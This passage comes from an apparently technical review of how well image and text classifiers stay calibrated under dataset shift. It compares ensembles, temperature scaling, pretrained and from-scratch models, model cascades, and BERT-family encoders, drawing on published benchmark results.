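The table gives results across the shifted versions of each test set. In a quarter of those versions, ECE was above the upper quartile.

| | ECE, median | ECE, upper quartile | Brier score, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.425 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.392 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.349 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.299 |
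| **ImageNet** | | | |
| Single network | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.726 |
| Dropout | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.754 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.667 |
| **Criteo** | | | |
| Single network | 0.097 | 0.135 | 0.385 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.113 | 0.149 | 0.391 |
| Dropout | 0.085 | 0.116 | 0.373 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.100 | 0.141 | 0.366 |

(These Brier scores are too large to include the division by the number of classes in the paper's formula.)

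Good calibration on familiar data did not predict good calibration under shift. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling had a lower-quartile ECE of 0.022, better than the ensemble's 0.031, but its upper-quartile ECE was 0.180, compared with the ensemble's 0.110. Choosing between the two on lightly corrupted images would therefore have favored the method that was worse calibrated on heavily corrupted ones. Performance on ordinary digits was also a poor guide to performance under shift. SVI had the lowest accuracy of any method on the ordinary test digits but by far the best Brier score under strong shift, because it was less often confidently wrong. That success did not carry over to the larger tasks. The researchers found SVI hard to get working on ImageNet, and it performed so badly on Criteo that they left it out of the main plots.

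Ensembles did best overall, but part of their Brier score advantage comes from higher accuracy. On ImageNet, dropout cut the median ECE from 0.102 to 0.043 but had a worse Brier score than the single network, because its probabilities distinguished the classes less well even though its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. Some gaps in the table are too small to matter. For example, the median ECEs on CIFAR-10, 0.034 for dropout and 0.037 for ensembles, differ by less than binning alone could produce.

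On the ad data, temperature scaling, the standard correction, made the median Brier score, NLL and ECE all worse than no correction. Ensembles were only average on ECE, and dropout had better Brier scores than ensembles once the researchers randomised more than 60% of the categorical values. Most of the rise in the Brier score came from its reliability component, so it was mainly due to miscalibration rather than a loss of useful information.

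About a quarter of the ads in the data got a click, so a model that ignored its input and always predicted 25% would have a Brier score of about 0.38 and an NLL of about 0.56. At a typical level of shift, the single network was no better than this baseline on Brier score (median 0.385) and much worse on NLL (median 0.788). The ensemble was only slightly better than the baseline, with a median Brier score of 0.366 and a median NLL of 0.552.

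### More networks or a bigger one

An ensemble of ten has ten times as many weights as a single network, so its advantage might come from size alone. To check, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters (small pattern detectors that slide across the image) in the CIFAR-10 network, with and without dropout. At medium to high shift, the wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated than the originals. Ensemble performance kept improving up to 50 members, but five were enough for most of the gain. Five members still need five times the computation and storage of a single network, which is a serious drawback for anyone who chose a small model to save money.

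The test of width covered only one kind of network, one dataset and one change in size. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) concluded instead that a single larger network can match an ensemble's accuracy, uncertainty estimates and robustness to shift. They found that an ensemble's performance on shifted data depended strongly on its performance on ordinary data, and that the diversity of its members contributed little. The two results are compatible if doubling the filters was too small a change or did little for accuracy on ordinary data. The 2019 test can't rule out a benefit from much larger networks, let alone pretrained ones.

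The main image results have held up. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 test with an 18-layer ResNet, four-member ensembles and 75 passes through the training data instead of the original 200. At the highest corruption strength, its results for single networks, dropout and ensembles closely matched those from 2019.

### What overconfidence costs at a fixed threshold

To save money, engineers often pair a small model with a larger one in a cascade. The small model answers when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes the input to the larger model.

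Suppose the small model is the one from the worked example of ECE, with a confidence of 0.95 on 600 of 1,000 inputs and 0.70 on the rest, and the threshold is 0.9. Before the shift, 93% of the 600 answers are correct, so the cascade accepts 42 errors. After the shift, only 80% are correct, so it accepts 120. The larger model never receives these 600 inputs, so it can't correct the errors. Even if it answered the other 400 perfectly, the cascade's accuracy would fall from 95.8% to 88%.

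The cascade still passes 400 inputs to the larger model, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show up in its running costs. If confidence had fallen to 0.80 along with accuracy, the 600 inputs it accepted would all have gone to the larger model too. Running costs would have risen, but the cascade would not have accepted the small model's errors on those inputs.

Calibration can degrade more on real data. Ovadia and colleagues also trained networks to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA, then tested them on a mix that included sequences from 60 other classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct. The unknown classes make this a harsher test than ordinary covariate shift.

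Raising the threshold helps only if correct answers still mostly get higher confidence than wrong ones, and no threshold can fully restore the cascade once that ranking deteriorates. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) measures how far a classifier falls short of a perfect ranking when it answers only its most confident cases. On CIFAR-10-C, the shortfall grew with the strength of the corruption. It also grew under shift on tissue images from a hospital that was not in the training data.

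The ranking also has to reflect what the larger model can do. Let $\eta_1(x)$ and $\eta_2(x)$ be the probabilities that the small and large models are right about input $x$, and let $c$ be the cost of calling the large one, in the same units as accuracy. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) shows that the best rule is to hand on $x$ when

$$\eta_2(x) - \eta_1(x) > c$$

A confidence threshold uses only an estimate of $\eta_1$. It works as well as the best rule if ranking inputs by $\eta_1$ gives the same order as ranking them by $\eta_1 - \eta_2$, as happens when the large model is equally reliable on every input. Shift can make the threshold less effective by making the small model's confidence a poor guide to $\eta_1$, or by lowering $\eta_2$ so much on some inputs that passing them to the large model isn't worthwhile.

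### Handoff between models under shift

Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, observed both failures. They trained a small, simple image network and a large 18-layer ResNet on clean images, then fine-tuned the small one to be confident when right and to spread its probability evenly when wrong. They kept the threshold at 0.7 throughout. On clean CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 75.2% for the small network alone, 94.1% for the large one and 92.2% for the cascade, whose estimated carbon emissions were about 60% of the large network's.

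They measured the quality of the handoff separately from accuracy:

$$s_d = \frac{\int_0^1 \bigl(\text{acc}_{\text{real}}(r) - \text{acc}_{\text{random}}(r)\bigr)\,dr}{\int_0^1 \bigl(\text{acc}_{\text{ideal}}(r) - \text{acc}_{\text{random}}(r)\bigr)\,dr}$$

Here $r$ is the share of inputs that the small model passes on, and each "acc" is the cascade's accuracy when it picks those inputs by confidence, at random, or ideally. A score of 1 means that picking by confidence is ideal, and 0 means that it is no better than picking at random.

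Image noise cut this score from 0.686 to about 0.35 on CIFAR-10. The large network was 84% accurate under the mildest noise, but the cascade's accuracy ranged from 38% to 58%, depending on the noise strength. Mitra and colleagues estimate that the large network could have recovered about 19 percentage points of accuracy lost to poor handoff. That estimate is rough because some of the related figures conflict. They report a 27-point gap between the small and large networks under the mildest noise, but the accuracies they give, 67% and 84%, differ by 17 points.

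On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, the second failure dominated. Under severe noise both networks were less than 10% accurate, so a better handoff could hardly have improved accuracy.

In sequences of 30 frames with slowly increasing blur, snow, noise or other disturbances, the small CIFAR-10 network passed between 34% and 39% of images to the stronger model, down from 50.5% on clean data. The cascade's accuracy fell from 92.2% to between 80% and 85%, because it relied more on the small network just as that network became less reliable. The cascade's answers also changed less often from one frame to the next, which an operator could easily mistake for stability.

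This is the most direct recent measurement of handoff under shift, but its error bars reflect differences between kinds of corruption, not between training runs. The "large" model is also a modest network trained for one task. With a pretrained model that stayed more accurate under shift, each input that the small model wrongly failed to hand off would reduce overall accuracy more.

There is less evidence on text, and it shows somewhat milder degradation. In *RouteNLP*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) built a system of four language models, from a compact fine-tuned DistilBERT up to GPT-4-Turbo, for work in finance, law and customer service. They used 500 examples per task and model to set the thresholds for passing a query to a larger model, so that the system would keep a poor answer at most 5% of the time. The rate was 4.2% on unshifted data, but rose to 6.8% when the queries became harder and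 8.1% under a 20% shift in domain. Costs rose by 56% in the domain test, so more work went to the expensive models, unlike in the image sequences, but not enough to meet the 5% target.

Models that process both images and text may have the same problem. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared only two models, the compact SmolVLM2-500M and a larger one, on corrupted images. Miscalibration varied so much between datasets that confidence was useless for deciding which answers to accept.

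In *Confident or Seek Stronger*, Chuang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested eight language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 14 question-answering datasets, handing uncertain questions to Llama-3.1-70B or GPT-4o mini. When they set the handoff thresholds for each dataset using only the other 13, accuracy at each handoff rate was close to what they got with thresholds from the dataset itself. Token probabilities and small classifiers that use the model's internal activations worked well as measures of confidence, but asking the model to state its confidence in words worked poorly.

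These were general-purpose pretrained models answering clean benchmark questions, so the study doesn't contradict the results on corrupted images. Chuang and colleagues attribute the transfer to each model's confidence scores having nearly the same distribution on every dataset. This lets a threshold carry over between datasets, but it also suggests poor calibration. If a model's accuracy differs between two datasets and its confidence doesn't, it must be miscalibrated on at least one of them. A cascade that uses such scores will pass on about the same share of questions from an easy dataset as from a hard one.

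## Image classifiers, from small networks to large pretrained ones

For several years, the evidence suggested that larger networks are worse calibrated. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that larger networks tended to have higher calibration error even as they made fewer mistakes. For example, a 110-layer ResNet was worse calibrated than a five-layer LeNet.

One reason to expect this is the usual training loss, negative log-likelihood. It is a proper score, so with unlimited data the network that minimises it would be perfectly calibrated. With limited data, a large network can learn to classify every training example correctly and then still lower the loss by becoming more confident. Raising the probability of the right class from 0.95 to 0.999 cuts the loss on an example from 0.051 to 0.001. The extra confidence carries over to new images, including some that the network gets wrong.

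Most studies have found that the much larger pretrained models of the following years were not badly overconfident on shifted images, although they would have been if the pattern had continued. There are important exceptions.

### Larger models on ordinary and corrupted images

In 2021, Minderer and colleagues released calibration measurements for 180 image models from 16 families. Their main analysis compared these seven:

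| Family | Design | Pretraining | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Convolutional network from 2012 | None | 62 |
| SimCLR | ResNet | Images without labels | 26–384 |
| BiT | ResNet | Large labelled collections | 26–937 |
| ResNeXt-WSL | Variant of ResNet | Social-media images with hashtags | 88–829 |
| ViT (Vision Transformer) | Transformer, a design first used for language | Large labelled collections | 87–633 |
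| MLP-Mixer | Only simple fully connected layers | Large labelled collections | 60–590 |
| CLIP | ResNet or ViT | Images paired with text | 26–88 |

Each model was tested on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on 75 corrupted copies of each (15 kinds of corruption at five strengths). Three more test sets contained different images of ImageNet classes. ImageNetV2 has new photographs collected by the original procedure, ImageNet-R has art, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions, and ImageNet-A has photographs chosen because a standard ResNet misclassifies them.

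On ordinary photographs, the larger models in most families still had slightly higher ECE than the smaller ones after temperature scaling. In ResNeXt-WSL, however, the larger models were both more accurate and better calibrated. Where ECE rose, the increases were small compared with the gains in accuracy. For example, one ViT model had an error rate of 19.4% and an ECE of 0.010, while a larger one had 11.8% and 0.017. ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT were more accurate and better calibrated than AlexNet and the networks that Guo and colleagues had tested.

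Corruption reversed the relationship with size. ECE generally rose as the corruption grew stronger, but it tended to rise more slowly in larger models. At high strengths, the larger members of most families were therefore the better calibrated ones. The reversal was clearest after temperature scaling on clean images, which removes each model's average overconfidence or underconfidence on familiar data. (Without that step, a family that starts out underconfident can even seem to improve under shift.)

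ECE rose most slowly in ViT and MLP-Mixer. Minderer and colleagues concluded that calibration in some recent model families declines so slowly that the loss of accuracy probably matters more in practice.

The results on the three other test sets were largely consistent with those on ImageNet, and the models that no other model beat on both accuracy and calibration were the same. The apparent conflict with Ovadia and colleagues' finding that good calibration on familiar data doesn't predict good calibration under shift may come from what each study compared. Ovadia and colleagues compared methods of producing probabilities, mostly with the same network design, while the 2021 study compared different designs with different pretraining. Temperature scaling can lower a network's ECE on familiar images without changing what the network has learned to distinguish, so there is little reason for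 the improvement to last under shift. A network with better features might keep its advantage.

Accuracy and calibration were also strongly correlated across the shifted datasets. In some families, ECE roughly followed a power law in the error rate, $\text{ECE} = a \cdot \text{error}^k$, with constants $a$ and $k$ that differed between families. Part of this correlation is expected, since adding random noise to a model's predictions would make both measures worse.

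The study's method of measuring ECE could add to it, because chance errors in small bins inflate ECE most for less accurate models. The researchers used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions, so each bin held 400 images for ordinary ImageNet photographs but only 75 for ImageNet-A.

The differences between families don't depend on this effect. Minderer and colleagues also computed Brier scores and negative log-likelihoods, which need no bins, and subtracted the part of each score that the model's error rate predicted. The families still differed in much the same way.

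### What a small difference in calibration costs

On ordinary photographs, a user may have to choose between a larger, more accurate model and a smaller, slightly better calibrated one. Minderer and colleagues compared the total penalty from each when the user can reject a model's least confident answers. Each rejection adds a fixed penalty, for example for a doctor's time to review a scan, and each wrong answer the user accepts adds another.

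Of two BiT models compared, the larger had an error rate 8 percentage points lower but an ECE 0.009 higher. The larger model had a lower total penalty for wrong and rejected answers at every tested ratio of the two penalties, as long as the user rejected no more than about 70% of the answers. A user who rejected more than that would have little reason to use a model.

The more accurate model was also nearly always the better choice in other pairs, including on ImageNet-R. One comparison was between a ResNeXt-WSL model and a ViT model whose error rate was 3 percentage points higher but whose ECE was 0.03 lower. Although the two differences are numerically equal, the more accurate ResNeXt-WSL model was the better choice in most practical settings.

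However, this comparison is largely insensitive to calibration because it assumes that both models reject the same share of images. If each rejects 20%, their rejection costs are equal, and the model with the lower total cost is the one that makes fewer mistakes on the other 80%. That depends on the model's accuracy and on how well its confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Multiplying every confidence by 0.9 would change the ECE but not the ranking, so the cost would stay the same.

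Calibration matters when the user derives a confidence threshold from the costs of reviews and wrong answers. Suppose a review costs $1 and a wrong answer costs $5. Accepting an answer is then cheaper than reviewing it only if it has less than a 20% chance of being wrong, so the threshold is 0.8. If answers with a confidence of 0.85 are right 85% of the time, accepting one costs $0.75 on average. If a shift lowers their accuracy to 70% but leaves their confidence at 0.85, accepting one costs $1.50 on average, but the system still accepts them.

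The result is good evidence that an ECE difference of about 0.01 shouldn't outweigh several points of accuracy, but it doesn't show that a system with a fixed threshold can tolerate the much larger calibration errors that appear under shift.

### A hundred pretrained models on unseen kinds of image

The test sets in the 2021 study all use ImageNet's classes, but many users fine-tune a pretrained model on a smaller dataset of their own. Naganuma and Hataya examined that case in *An Empirical Investigation of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023), using 100 pretrained models, from a RegNet with 3 million parameters to a ViT with 631 million.

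Each dataset has several domains, or kinds or sources of image. In PACS, for example, the model learns seven classes, such as dogs, from cartoons, photographs and sketches, and then must recognise them in works of art. OfficeHome has 65 classes of everyday objects, and DomainNet has 345 classes. VLCS combines four collections of ordinary photographs, so its domains are much more alike. The researchers chose the fine-tuning settings using only images from the training domains, as a real user would have to.

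Larger models were usually more accurate on the unseen domain, except on VLCS. The table gives averages over three training runs for some of the models.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | PACS | OfficeHome | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 82.8% | 60.5% | 73.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 60 | 89.2% | 65.4% | 73.7% |
| ViT-small | 22 | 84.9% | 63.9% | 77.7% |
| ViT-base | 87 | 87.0% | 69.9% | 77.7% |
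| ConvNeXt-small | 50 | 92.6% | 76.2% | 79.6% |
| ConvNeXt-base | 89 | 93.5% | 77.2% | 77.9% |

Calibration followed a similar trend. ECE on the unseen domain fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so each doubling in size lowered it by about the same amount. Network design also affected accuracy, with ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, scoring much higher than a ViT of nearly the same size.

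Two families, VGG and MLP-Mixer, were exceptions to the trend in ECE. Parameter count is a poor guide to calibration if the training didn't make good use of the parameters. VGG, an old design, has 133 million to 144 million parameters but is less accurate on ImageNet than a ResNet-50 with a fifth as many. The larger of the two MLP-Mixer models tested was less accurate on ImageNet than the smaller one (72.1%, compared with 76.6%). MLP-Mixer was among the best calibrated families in the 2021 study, but the versions in that study had been pretrained on about 300 million images or more, while these were pretrained on the much smaller ImageNet-21k.

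High ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict accuracy or calibration on the unseen domains either. EfficientNets, designed by an automated search for high validation accuracy, did worse on these domains than their ImageNet accuracy suggested, and their calibration was worse too. Some newer training recipes raised a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by more than 5 points, but after fine-tuning, the new models were often less accurate than the original and not always better calibrated. Naganuma and Hataya suspect that these designs and recipes overfit to ImageNet. They recommend large models with generic pretraining over models tuned for one benchmark.

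The researchers also used adaptive calibration error, which sets the bin edges so that each bin holds the same number of predictions, to check that the trend didn't depend on how they computed ECE. The two measures gave almost the same values, so equal-width bins probably didn't create the trend. But chance errors inflate both measures and may account for a little of the large models' apparent advantage.

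The trend was similar for most unseen domains but looked different for two easy ones, photographs in PACS and product pictures in OfficeHome. On the product pictures, a very large ConvNeXt did worse than smaller ones. On Camelyon17, which contains tissue images from five hospitals, every model was more than 90% accurate on the unseen hospital and had an ECE close to zero. Larger models were still slightly better, but a small pretrained model would have been adequate. The benefit of size therefore depends on how difficult the shift is.

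### Pretrained models and networks trained from scratch

Even the smallest models in that study were pretrained. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) also covers networks trained from random weights, and it uses shifts that occur in practice instead of artificial corruptions.

| Images | What changes | Classes |
|---|---|---|
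| Photographs (Living17) | Subtypes within each class | 17 |
| Photographs (Entity30) | Subtypes within each class | 30 |
| Tissue slides (CameLyon) | Staining, at other hospitals | 2 |
| Chest X-rays (CXR) | Scanner, patients, frequency of disease | 2 |
| Photographs of the retina (RETINA) | Equipment, country, frequency of disease | 5 |
| Mammograms (EMBED) | Scanner | 4 |
| Wildlife cameras (iCam) | Location, frequency of species | 182 |
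| Pictures of objects (DomainNet) | Photographs to sketches, paintings and other styles; class frequencies | 345 |

In the retina task, for example, the models were trained to grade diabetic eye disease on American images and tested on French and Indian ones. The equipment ranged from high-quality scanners to mobile phone cameras. In the mammogram task, the models were trained on images from one type of scanner and tested on images from several others. Class frequencies change in four of the eight tasks, so the shift in those tasks is partly label shift.

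Roschewitz and colleagues trained 240 models from random weights and fine-tuned another 180 from foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data. The models trained from random weights used six network designs, from the compact MobileNet to ViT-Base. The fine-tuned models used the foundation models' image encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, from which a classifier can predict the class. The researchers fine-tuned four encoders for every task, including CLIP's encoder and DINOv2's, the latter pretrained on images without labels. For the medical tasks they added a fifth, BioMedCLIP, which learned from biomedical images and text. They trained each network on each of its tasks with five different losses.

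The fine-tuned models were consistently better calibrated than the networks trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data, even though the networks trained from scratch had a correction designed for shifted data. The fine-tuned models had lower ECE and substantially lower Brier scores. The advantage was larger in the Brier score partly because that score also rewards their higher accuracy. Correction improved the calibration of the fine-tuned models too, so pretraining hadn't eliminated miscalibration.

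This is the strongest evidence here that pretraining helps under realistic shifts, since it covers several kinds of medical image as well as ordinary photographs. Size doesn't seem to explain the advantage, because the larger networks trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated than the smaller ones, much as Guo and colleagues had found. But the study compares foundation models only with networks that had no pretraining, and engineers who want a compact classifier usually start from a compact network pretrained on ImageNet. The study therefore can't show how much of the advantage a small pretrained network would share.

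Training from scratch is also a greater disadvantage when data are scarce. Living17 has only 37,570 training images, which is few for a network as large as ViT-Base, so some of the gap may reflect how little the networks trained from scratch could learn from them.

### Street scenes, where accuracy and calibration part ways

The studies discussed so far cover models that give one answer per image, whereas semantic segmentation models label every pixel, for example as road, car or pedestrian. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2023) examined whether newer segmentation models had become more reliable. It found that accuracy under shift had improved a great deal but calibration had not.

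All the models were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from 50 European cities in daylight and mostly good weather. The two shifted test datasets were IDD, which shows streets in and around Hyderabad and Bangalore, and ACDC, which shows streets in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The newer models were three transformer families and ConvNeXt, and the older ones used ResNets. The accuracy measure was mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a class by their combined area, then averages over the classes.

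From Cityscapes to ACDC, the error (100% minus mIoU) roughly tripled for the ResNet models but only doubled for the newer ones. Relative calibration error rose about 40-fold for every model. Before temperature scaling, accuracy and calibration had no clear relationship on any of the three datasets. de Jorge and colleagues point out that this contradicts Minderer and colleagues' finding that more accurate classifiers were also better calibrated under shift.

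The 40-fold increase is so large partly because calibration error on Cityscapes was close to zero, but an ECE of around 0.2 on ACDC is still a large error. A self-driving car that relied on these probabilities at night would be badly misled, even with a model that recognised far more of the scene than its predecessors.

After temperature scaling on Cityscapes images, better-calibrated transformers showed a mild tendency to be more accurate under shift. Among the ResNets, the best calibrated were generally the least accurate under shift. ConvNeXt seemed worse calibrated than other models of similar accuracy. Newer models as a group were still no better calibrated than older ones.

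On ACDC, the newer models' confidence was better at separating correct pixels from incorrect ones, although the ResNet models were better at this on Cityscapes. A user who discards a fixed share of the least confident pixels could therefore benefit from a newer model in bad weather, even though its confidence is too high overall. However, the small ResNet-18's confidence was the most useful for telling whole Cityscapes images apart from shifted ones, and more accurate models tended to do worse at this. A model that handles fog well is less likely to lose confidence on foggy images, so its confidence is less useful for detecting the shift.

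These results show that better accuracy under shift doesn't guarantee better calibration. They don't establish that segmentation causes the difference, because the shifts were natural and sometimes severe, and the models differed in design, training recipe and age.

### Satellite images, where specialised pretraining did worse

Most of the foundation models in the 2025 study were general ones. For fields with their own kinds of images, developers often pretrain on those images, hoping the model will suit the field's tasks better. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested this for satellite and aerial images in *Beyond Accuracy*. They compared eight encoders pretrained on such images, seven pretrained on everyday images, and a baseline encoder with no learned features.

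The researchers left each encoder's weights unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its features. They used four classification datasets and applied three kinds of artificial corruption (clouds with their shadows, sensor noise, and blur from the satellite's motion) at five strengths each. On clean images, the satellite encoders had an average accuracy of 84.7% and an average ECE of 0.034, almost the same as the general encoders' 83.9% and 0.038. Under corruption, the satellite encoders had the higher average ECE in all 15 combinations of corruption and strength.

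| Average ECE | Strength 1 | Strength 3 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clouds** | | | |
| Satellite encoders | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| General encoders | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| **Sensor noise** | | | |
| Satellite encoders | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| General encoders | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| **Motion blur** | | | |
| Satellite encoders | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| General encoders | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

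Nearly all the models became overconfident. Under medium sensor noise, average accuracy across the 16 encoders was 15%, so the satellite encoders' ECE of 0.69 implies that their average confidence was still roughly 0.8. Corruption this severe makes any model nearly useless, but the gap between the groups is also clear under medium blur, where average accuracy was 66%.

Larger model size did little to prevent miscalibration. MobileNetV3, a general-purpose network with about 4 million parameters, had an ECE of 0.27 under medium cloud. Six of the eight satellite encoders did worse, including Prithvi (0.59) and TerraMind (0.51). Swin-Tiny, another fairly small general-purpose network, had the lowest ECE (0.09), but it was only average under motion blur.

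To look for an explanation, Lehmann and colleagues measured how well the arrangement of images in feature space survived corruption, on a scale where 1 means no change. The average was about 0.82 for the satellite encoders and 0.61 for the general ones. The satellite encoders' features therefore moved less, but their accuracy fell just as much. If the features of a cloudy image stay close to those of a clear one, the linear classifier has no basis for lowering its confidence. Highly confident wrong predictions on images whose features had moved more than average made up 14% of the total for the satellite encoders and 6% for the general ones.

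The evidence for this explanation is a correlation across 15 encoders, and at least one doesn't fit. Panopticon, a satellite encoder designed to work with any sensor, has features that move little, but it produced the fewest errors of this kind. The two groups also differ in architecture, size and training recipe. Pretraining often exposes general encoders to blurred and recoloured images, while it mostly exposes satellite encoders to cropped, flipped or partly hidden ones. This greater exposure to degraded images may explain the general encoders' results instead.

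The choice of colour bands doesn't explain the gap. Two of the four datasets contain only ordinary colour images, so every encoder received the same input. On those datasets, the ECE under medium cloud was still 0.44 for the satellite group and 0.25 for the general group. Fine-tuning the whole encoder might change the result, since training a linear classifier on fixed features leaves the encoder unchanged.

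Calibration on clean images was almost no help in choosing an encoder. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the encoders by ECE on clean images and again on moderately cloudy ones. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relationship. This differs from the 2021 results on ImageNet, but these encoders were much harder to tell apart. Their clean ECEs all lay between 0.020 and 0.064, and three of the four test sets had only about 1,000 images, so part of the clean ranking was probably due to chance.

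On clean images, discarding the least confident 10% of predictions raised the accuracy of the rest. This gain shrank to zero as the corruption grew stronger, and it became slightly negative for a few encoders. At that point the confidences were too high and also no longer ranked the answers usefully, so users could not protect themselves by rejecting doubtful answers. The cost comparison from 2021 would then favour the more accurate model only because confidence was no longer useful.

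### CLIP without fine-tuning

Reports conflict on the calibration of models that classify images without training on the task. CLIP compares an image with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and a softmax turns the similarity scores into probabilities. CLIP was trained to match images with their captions, not to produce probabilities for a particular list of classes.

Minderer and colleagues found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy on ImageNet. Naganuma and Hataya tested three versions of CLIP on four multi-domain datasets. These were about as accurate as the fine-tuned models, but their calibration got worse as the image encoder grew from 38 million to 88 million parameters. In the fine-tuned models, they found that calibration improved with size.

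The two findings may both be right, because the first compares CLIP with other models and the second compares versions of CLIP with one another. Three versions are also too few to establish an effect of size, particularly as the two smaller ones use ResNets and the largest uses a ViT. In addition, ImageNet has 1,000 classes and PACS has seven, and the same similarity scores produce higher confidence when the probability is divided among fewer classes.

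It is also unclear whether these datasets are much of a shift for CLIP. Naganuma and Hataya note that CLIP's pretraining data include images from domains such as sketches, so good results on sketches may not show that it can handle unfamiliar kinds of image.

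## Text classifiers, from compact encoders to BERT and RoBERTa

Researchers usually test text classifiers under dataset shift by fine-tuning a model on one dataset and testing it on another from a different source with the same labels, rather than by artificially corrupting the text. Most of the models are text encoders with a small classification layer added. The best known are BERT (Google, 2018) and RoBERTa (Facebook, 2019). Both have the same basic design and were pretrained to fill in hidden words, but RoBERTa was pretrained on much more text.

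In these tests, larger pretrained encoders have usually stayed better calibrated than smaller ones. But the advantage almost disappears on one standard pair of datasets, and in a 2026 test of newer encoders, the larger ones were calibrated worse.

### Three pairs of datasets

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, used three pairs:

- **SNLI to MNLI.** The model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. SNLI's sentences come from image captions, while MNLI's come from many kinds of speech and writing.
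- **Quora to Twitter.** The model decides whether two texts mean the same thing. It learns from questions on the website Quora and then judges pairs of tweets.
- **SWAG to HellaSWAG.** The model picks the most plausible continuation of a sentence from four. HellaSWAG is a harder version built to exploit the statistical biases of pretrained models.

They compared two small networks, DA (382,000 parameters) and ESIM (4 million), with BERT and RoBERTa (about 110 million each). The small networks were not pretrained, although both started from word vectors learned from a large body of text. The table gives averages over five training runs, before any correction. ECE is in percentage points here and in the rest of this section, so 7.03 means 0.0703.

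| | Accuracy, first dataset | Accuracy, second dataset | ECE, first dataset | ECE, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SNLI to MNLI** | | | | |
| DA | 84.6% | 57.1% | 1.02 | 8.79 |
| ESIM | 88.3% | 60.9% | 1.33 | 12.78 |
| BERT | 90.0% | 73.5% | 2.54 | 7.03 |
| RoBERTa | 91.2% | 78.8% | 1.93 | 3.62 |
| **Quora to Twitter** | | | | |
| DA | 85.9% | 83.4% | 3.37 | 9.79 |
| ESIM | 87.8% | 84.0% | 3.65 | 8.38 |
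| BERT | 90.3% | 87.6% | 2.71 | 8.51 |
| RoBERTa | 91.1% | 86.7% | 2.33 | 9.55 |
| **SWAG to HellaSWAG** | | | | |
| DA | 46.8% | 32.5% | 5.98 | 40.37 |
| ESIM | 52.1% | 32.1% | 7.01 | 19.57 |
| BERT | 79.4% | 34.5% | 2.49 | 12.62 |
| RoBERTa | 82.5% | 41.7% | 1.76 | 11.93 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) rose under shift for every model on every dataset pair. On MNLI and HellaSWAG, both pretrained models were better calibrated than both small models. On MNLI, however, BERT's ECE was less than 2 points below that of the decomposable attention model (DA), although BERT's accuracy was 16 percentage points higher.

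The clearest evidence for the pretrained models comes from HellaSWAG, where BERT was hardly more accurate than DA or ESIM. None of the three was far above the 25% expected from guessing, so differences in accuracy can't explain why BERT's ECE was so much lower. A model's average confidence is at most its accuracy plus its ECE, and it equals that sum if the model is overconfident at every confidence level. On that assumption, BERT's average confidence fell from about 80% on SWAG to 47% on HellaSWAG, while DA's rose from at most 53% to about 73% even as its accuracy fell.

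The tweets don't fit the pattern. RoBERTa's ECE was 9.55, worse than ESIM's 8.38, although RoBERTa was more accurate.

### One family in five sizes

BERT and ESIM differ in size, design and pretraining. *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration* (Dan and Roth, 2021) isolates the effect of size better by comparing five BERT models with the same pretraining data and type of architecture. The models range from Tiny, with two layers and 4 million parameters, to BERT-base, with 12 layers and 110 million.

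On familiar data, the smallest model was about as well calibrated as the largest. Its ECE on SNLI was 2.61, against 2.70 for BERT-base, and it had the lower ECE on four of the six datasets tested. Nothing in these results suggested that the smallest model would become badly calibrated on unfamiliar data.

The next table shows the results on MNLI. Dan and Roth fine-tuned each model once on MNLI's training data and once on SNLI, so the comparison separates the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the test questions.

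| Model | Layers | Accuracy after training on MNLI | ECE after training on MNLI | Accuracy after training on SNLI | ECE after training on SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2 | 69.7% | 3.61 | 47.7% | 19.64 |
| Mini | 4 | 76.1% | 4.75 | 56.6% | 15.61 |
| Small | 4 | 78.0% | 4.28 | 57.6% | 14.55 |
| Medium | 8 | 80.2% | 4.79 | 63.1% | 15.43 |
| BERT-base | 12 | 84.0% | 4.72 | 69.9% | 7.25 |

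The smallest of the five models had the lowest ECE after training on MNLI but by far the highest after training on SNLI. For the SNLI-trained models, ECE improved unevenly with size. The three middle models had nearly the same ECE, and most of the improvement came with the step up to BERT-base. The gap between the smallest and largest models remained after temperature scaling.

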